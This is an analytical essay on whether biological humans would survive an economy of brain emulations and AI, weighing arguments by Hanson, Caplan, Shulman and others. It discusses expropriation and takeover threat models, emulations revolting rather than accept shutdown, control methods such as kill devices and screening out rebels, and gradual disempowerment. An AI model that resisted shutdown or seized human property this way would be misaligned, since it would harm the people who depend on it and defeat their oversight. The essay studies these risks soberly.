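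Whether open research is safer also depends on computer security. Publishing the methods and code would let rivals catch up, so no project could keep a long lead. If computers are secure, anyone who uses the code still has to pay for hardware, which limits how many copies they can run. If computers are insecure, publication also gives a working emulation to people who intend to run it on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open methods because they see some reason to think that computers can be made secure. Secrecy is easier to reverse, though, because a project can publish its code later but can't take it back if computers turn out to be insecure.

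## Whether biological humans would survive

If no single project takes control, most humans in Hanson's scenario end up living on investments in an economy that no longer needs their work. They depend on emulations, who outnumber them and run the factories, to keep respecting their shares and land titles. Hanson thinks there are good reasons to hope emulations will do so, but Caplan and Shulman have each argued that these reasons are weak.

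### Why short people don't kill tall people

Hanson asked in 1994 what would happen if emulations refused to repay their loans and took everything by force. He compared this to today's children refusing to pay for Social Security when they grow up, or short people killing all the tall people tonight, neither of which anyone fears. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members coordinated, yet they rarely try. Short people don't revolt because some of their best friends are tall, and because they know that blond people might be next and that nobody can tell where the killing would end.

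Robin Hanson thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart or belong to different cultures, as in wars between neighbouring nations and rebellions by ethnic minorities and slaves. He therefore wants emulations to live and work among humans, and to lend and trade through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or owning them. Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of his forecast. In *The Age of Em*, humans live far from the emulations' cities. He would also accept a tax to compensate displaced workers, but it can't be very high if heavy taxes provoke revolt.

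The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why robbing a minority is difficult. Law works as a promise by a large majority to take the victim's side. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a new majority in secret, and everyone they approach can report them. If the plot succeeds, the robbers are left in a smaller society that has just shown it will rob minorities, so many of them should worry about being next. The post acknowledges that compassion might also be part of what protects minorities, since most people wouldn't rob left-handed people even if they could do it safely. This raises serious doubt about whether law would restrain AI, but less doubt about emulations, who would start with ordinary human compassion.

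In his 2009 post *Prefer law to values*, Hanson argues that someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices, people she likes, and little theft or violence, rather than study how its people answer surveys about values. He wants humans and machines to share the law that the machines use to keep the peace among themselves, because the machines would then have their own reasons to preserve it.

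How well this protects humans depends partly on how much they own. Let h be the human share of all wealth, q the chance that seizing it causes wider disorder, and L the fraction of all wealth that the disorder would destroy. Emulations as a group come out ahead, on average, if

h > q × L

Suppose seizing human wealth carries a 10 per cent chance of disorder that destroys half of everything. Emulations could then expect to gain from seizure if humans own more than 5 per cent of all wealth. By this measure, humans would be safe with 2 per cent but a very tempting target with half, so the danger is greatest early on, when they still own most of the economy. The formula treats emulations as one group that shares what it seizes, but in practice they would first have to solve the coordination problem that the blog post describes.

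Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal game theory to make a related argument about AI. They find that under present law, humans and AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, even though the conflict badly harms both. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property, as companies do. Such rights help most when each side has something the other wants to keep buying. Retired humans would have capital to lend but hardly any work to sell, so they would depend more on the emulations' fear of setting a precedent.

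### A thousand generations

Caplan objects that emulations would have a very long time to change their minds. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), he points out that fast emulations live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he says, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent. These figures imply about 100 emulation generations per human year.

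If the chance of conflict is p in each generation, the chance of at least one conflict in n generations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of conflict were much lower, at 0.1 per cent per emulation generation, and emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, a thousand of their generations would pass in one human generation. The chance of conflict in that time would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

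Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what happens after the era ends, a year or two after it begins. The short era does reduce the risk. Two years at a thousand times human speed is about 80 generations of 25 years, so a risk of 0.1 per cent per generation adds up to about 8 per cent. But most humans alive at the start would expect to live for decades after the era ends.

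Caplan replied that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out within a year. His own arithmetic supports a weaker claim, because 40 per cent is less than an even chance and people can be expropriated without being killed. But losing everything they own could be fatal for people who can't earn a wage.

The calculation also assumes that every generation faces the same risk and that a peaceful generation is no evidence about the risk to later ones. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that shared law works and the risk is zero, and a 10 per cent chance that it works badly and the risk is 1 per cent per generation. The average risk is still 0.1 per cent per generation, but most of the uncertainty is now about whether shared law works. A few hundred peaceful generations would be good evidence that it does.

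| Risk per emulation generation | Chance of conflict in 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Always 0.1 per cent, and independent | 63% |
| Nine chances in ten of no risk, one in ten of 1 per cent | 10% |
| Starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 100 generations | 13% |
| Starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every 100 generations | Almost certain |

Caplan expects the risk to rise. In his Econlib summary of the book, he says that emulations would develop a separate identity and their own social networks within a few generations, which could lead to genocide. This is plausible, since most of their friends would be other emulations and a conversation with a human would seem to take months. But the idea of a generation doesn't fit emulations well, because they could restart a saved copy of someone whose human children are still alive. A city that wanted to stay on good terms with humans could keep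 such people in office. An attack would also need weapons and robots, which take time to build even if their designers think fast.

There are no emulations to observe, so nobody can estimate p from data, and published figures like Caplan's and Bostrom's rest on judgement alone. Caplan chose 0.5 per cent to illustrate his argument, and Bostrom's figure of at least 25 per cent is for existential disaster from all causes.

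### Evicting the Alices

Shulman raised a more immediate threat in 2008. His post "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, is about emulations who can no longer pay rent on their hardware. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live in a Google server farm and specialise in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, learn the new one and do the same work more cheaply. The Alices realise that Google will soon switch them all off.

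Shulman doubts that emulations would quietly accept being shut down when they can't pay to keep running. They could turn to politics or violence to get the capital they need, and they would find allies among the many other emulations facing the same fate. In such a fight, numbers, skills and weapons often matter more than legal ownership. The humans who own the hardware would then lose it, unless somebody could reliably make emulations obey even when obedience meant death. But a government with that control could also use it to build a singleton. Shulman concludes that humans could keep their wealth in Hanson's scenario only if such a takeover were also feasible.

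Hanson replied the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and that few of those societies were totalitarian. He also suggested several ways for lenders to avoid a revolt:

- fit bodies with devices that can find and disable them, as some lenders do with cars
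- introduce new versions slowly, so that large groups don't all face eviction at once
- keep copies who will become obsolete together on hardware in different places
- train each clan in several trades, so that it survives when one becomes obsolete
- choose people who don't rebel, even in simulated tests
- have another copy of the same person switch them off

Hanson's historical examples don't fully support his argument. They show that people can submit to terrible treatment, but his own 1994 essay lists slaves among the groups that revolt. Starving villagers also had few ways to fight back, whereas the Alices are expert programmers who may know the server farm better than its owners do.

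Retirement might be a better answer. Hanson mentions that lenders might have to promise evicted emulations a minimum quality of life, perhaps forever, in a cheap and slow virtual world. If running costs are proportional to speed, an emulation who worked at a thousand times human speed on hardware costing $1,000 a day could retire to human speed for $1 a day. Memory would make this harder, because a slow mind needs as much of it as a fast one. Retirees would have to take turns on fast memory and spend the rest of their time in cheaper storage. Hanson thinks societies able to avoid such promises without frequent revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage, so retirement might need a law to protect it.

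Shulman agreed in the comments that Hanson's methods could work, and took this as support for his point about control. He asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to use those methods to establish a singleton. Hanson gave no probability, but said that repossessing bodies and checking job candidates' records were nowhere near enough to produce a totalitarian world. He asked Shulman to explain the model behind his fears, and Shulman said that would take several more posts.

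Hanson is right that most items on the list don't require exceptional obedience. Staggered evictions, for example, make it harder for rebels to coordinate and would do little to help a dictator. But a test that finds workers who won't rebel would also help a government choose its guards, so Shulman's worry fully applies to such a test.

### Landlords and treaty lands

Hanson has compared humans among emulations to foragers and subsistence farmers in the industrial world, groups that economic change left behind. Caplan replied on Econlib by imagining that those foragers and farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He thinks they would hardly be marginal, even if none of them ran a company.

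Some groups in history did own what newcomers wanted. Native American nations held land under treaties with the United States, whose citizens valued property rights highly. In 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided tribal land into individual plots and opened much of the remainder to settlers. By 1934 Native American holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million, while the settlers' titles stayed fairly secure.

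This is the hardest case for Hanson's argument about precedent. If robbing one group puts everyone's property at risk, the settlers should have been afraid to do it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that when an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, the robbers can treat the theft as a special case and expect it to stop there. The post therefore recommends blurring the line between humans and machines with many kinds of machines, human-machine mixtures, and ordinary friendship and trade.

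Britain's great landowners did much better. They stayed rich through the Industrial Revolution, although factories overtook farming and the landowners did little of the work. Many owned coal mines or the land under growing towns, and some married into industrial families, the kind of integration Hanson recommends. But they also dominated Parliament for most of that time, and humans could not count on such power among emulations. Russia's landowners lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution. During the American occupation after the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell most of their rented fields, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. The Japanese landlords survived, but they could still work for a living.

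These cases suggest that owners who no longer do useful work keep their property when they have political power or close ties to the people who replace them. But a handful of well-known examples aren't enough to estimate a probability, and none of them involves a group that nobody would ever need to hire again.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that AIs who own property will protect everyone's property. He cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote "first they came for" about the victims of the Nazis. Niemöller initially supported Hitler and objected only when the regime reached members of his own congregation. Guive reads this as a lesson in why people should defend others' rights. Niemöller's example also shows that people may learn that lesson too late to help the first victims.

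Hanson's favourite comparison for biological humans is today's retirees, whom workers could rob but don't. He concedes, in a passage that one website reproduces under the title *Futurist Cinema*, that workers expect to retire one day while emulations don't expect to become human. He answers that emulations will have their own retirees, who will be vulnerable in similar ways. This helps humans only if emulations think of both groups as retirees. They could just as easily see retired emulations as their elders and humans as a different species.

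The way humans treat emulations could sharpen the division between them. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports Caplan's view that emulations would start as slaves, because most people and their laws wouldn't regard them as human. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that people would treat them worse than other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan expects emulations to own nothing, while Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly. Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks employers would copy only the most docile, robot-like people, but Hanson says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. If Caplan is right about slavery and Hanson is right about personality, there would be the kind of sharp division that Hanson says leads to revolt.

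### When governments no longer need taxpayers

Humans could also lose influence without a revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more inclusive. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens.

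AI could end every government's dependence on its people by replacing most taxpayers, as well as the police and soldiers who might refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying everyone an income from AI profits would then solve an economic problem but create a political one, because people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people remain wealthy but no longer decide much. In "absolute disempowerment", they can't meet their basic needs, because AI outbids them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains they need. The paper argues that this second outcome could plausibly end in human extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose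 their jobs and eventually can't afford to survive.

The comparison with oil states is much better evidence that humans would lose influence than that they would starve. Qatar and Kuwait restrict political power but give their citizens generous benefits. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one. It is more plausible that humans would die because they were outbid for land and other necessities. If output doubled every 18 months and land prices rose as fast, someone on a fixed income could afford about a hundredth as much land after ten years. People whose investments grew as fast as the economy would keep up.

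*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Unemployed people who can still vote or sabotage data centres might interrupt that improvement. They would have less time to do so in an economy that doubled every few weeks.

Kulveit and colleagues are writing about AI, and their argument applies only partly to minds that began as human:

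- **Work and taxes.** This part applies fully. An emulated accountant replaces a human one as completely as an AI would, and a government can tax her employer.
- **Soldiers.** An emulated soldier might remember her human parents and refuse to fire on people like them. An army of loyal copies, as Shulman described, would remove that check.
- **Spending.** Emulations might still pay for songs and stories that humans also enjoy. They would have no use for wheat or hospitals.
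- **Law.** Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would write laws too complex for people to follow. Emulated lawyers would think like human ones, but at a thousand times human speed they could finish two years of legal work in under 18 hours. Humans would have to hire emulations to keep up with the changes.
- **Votes.** If every copy could vote, a single clan could outnumber all humans. If copies couldn't, emulations would have a grievance against humans.

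*Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines humans as very poor "idle rentiers" who can't afford the advanced medicine around them. The notes call this possible but not especially likely, as long as humans have some investments, don't lose too much to theft or clever manoeuvring, and don't multiply too fast. The last condition matters because a family that doubled in size every generation would have to divide its capital among more and more people.

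Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic. It argues that very clever emulations would find a way to take all of the humans' income, and that humans would then die out unless emulations gave them welfare. It doesn't explain how emulations would take the income. Emulations who compete with one another have reason to pay humans for the use of their capital, as they would pay any other investor, so the emulations' cleverness alone doesn't make humans poor. That cleverness matters more when humans sign contracts they don't understand or trust an emulated adviser who cheats them.

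### Would emulated successors count as survivors?

If every biological human died and emulations carried on, people could reasonably disagree about whether humanity had survived. Hanson, who thinks of emulations as descendants, notes that foragers despised the farming way of life and farmers despised the industrial one. He thinks an emulation civilisation might be much better than ours at avoiding extinction.

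The comparison with descendants leaves out how the earlier generation disappears. Humans might disappear because they chose to become emulations and had few children, or because emulations killed them. The same civilisation could follow in either case, but killing eight billion people would be a catastrophe whoever came afterwards.

Even if a person can survive as her emulation, very few of the victims would survive this way unless scanning became cheap enough for ordinary people. Hanson expects about a thousand clans, each copied from one person, to earn most wages. That is one original person for every eight million people alive today.

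A great deal then depends on whether emulations are conscious.

| | Emulations are conscious | Emulations are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Two populations whose lives matter | Humans are the only people who benefit |
| Humans die | Mass death, but people remain | Nobody is left to benefit from anything |

Scientific American's article calls replacement by unconscious emulations the biggest risk of the technology. In some theories, consciousness comes from interactions between the parts of a brain, which a faithful emulation would reproduce. Other people think it requires living tissue, and Caplan asks why a mere simulation would be conscious. Asking the emulations wouldn't settle the matter. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a working copy has to act as if it feels, because the original did, so it would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was.

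Bostrom fears that competition could favour minds without experience, so even conscious emulations might not stay conscious. People who would welcome emulated descendants therefore have their own reason to keep biological humans alive, because if emulations lack consciousness or lose it, humans will be the only ones left who can enjoy anything.
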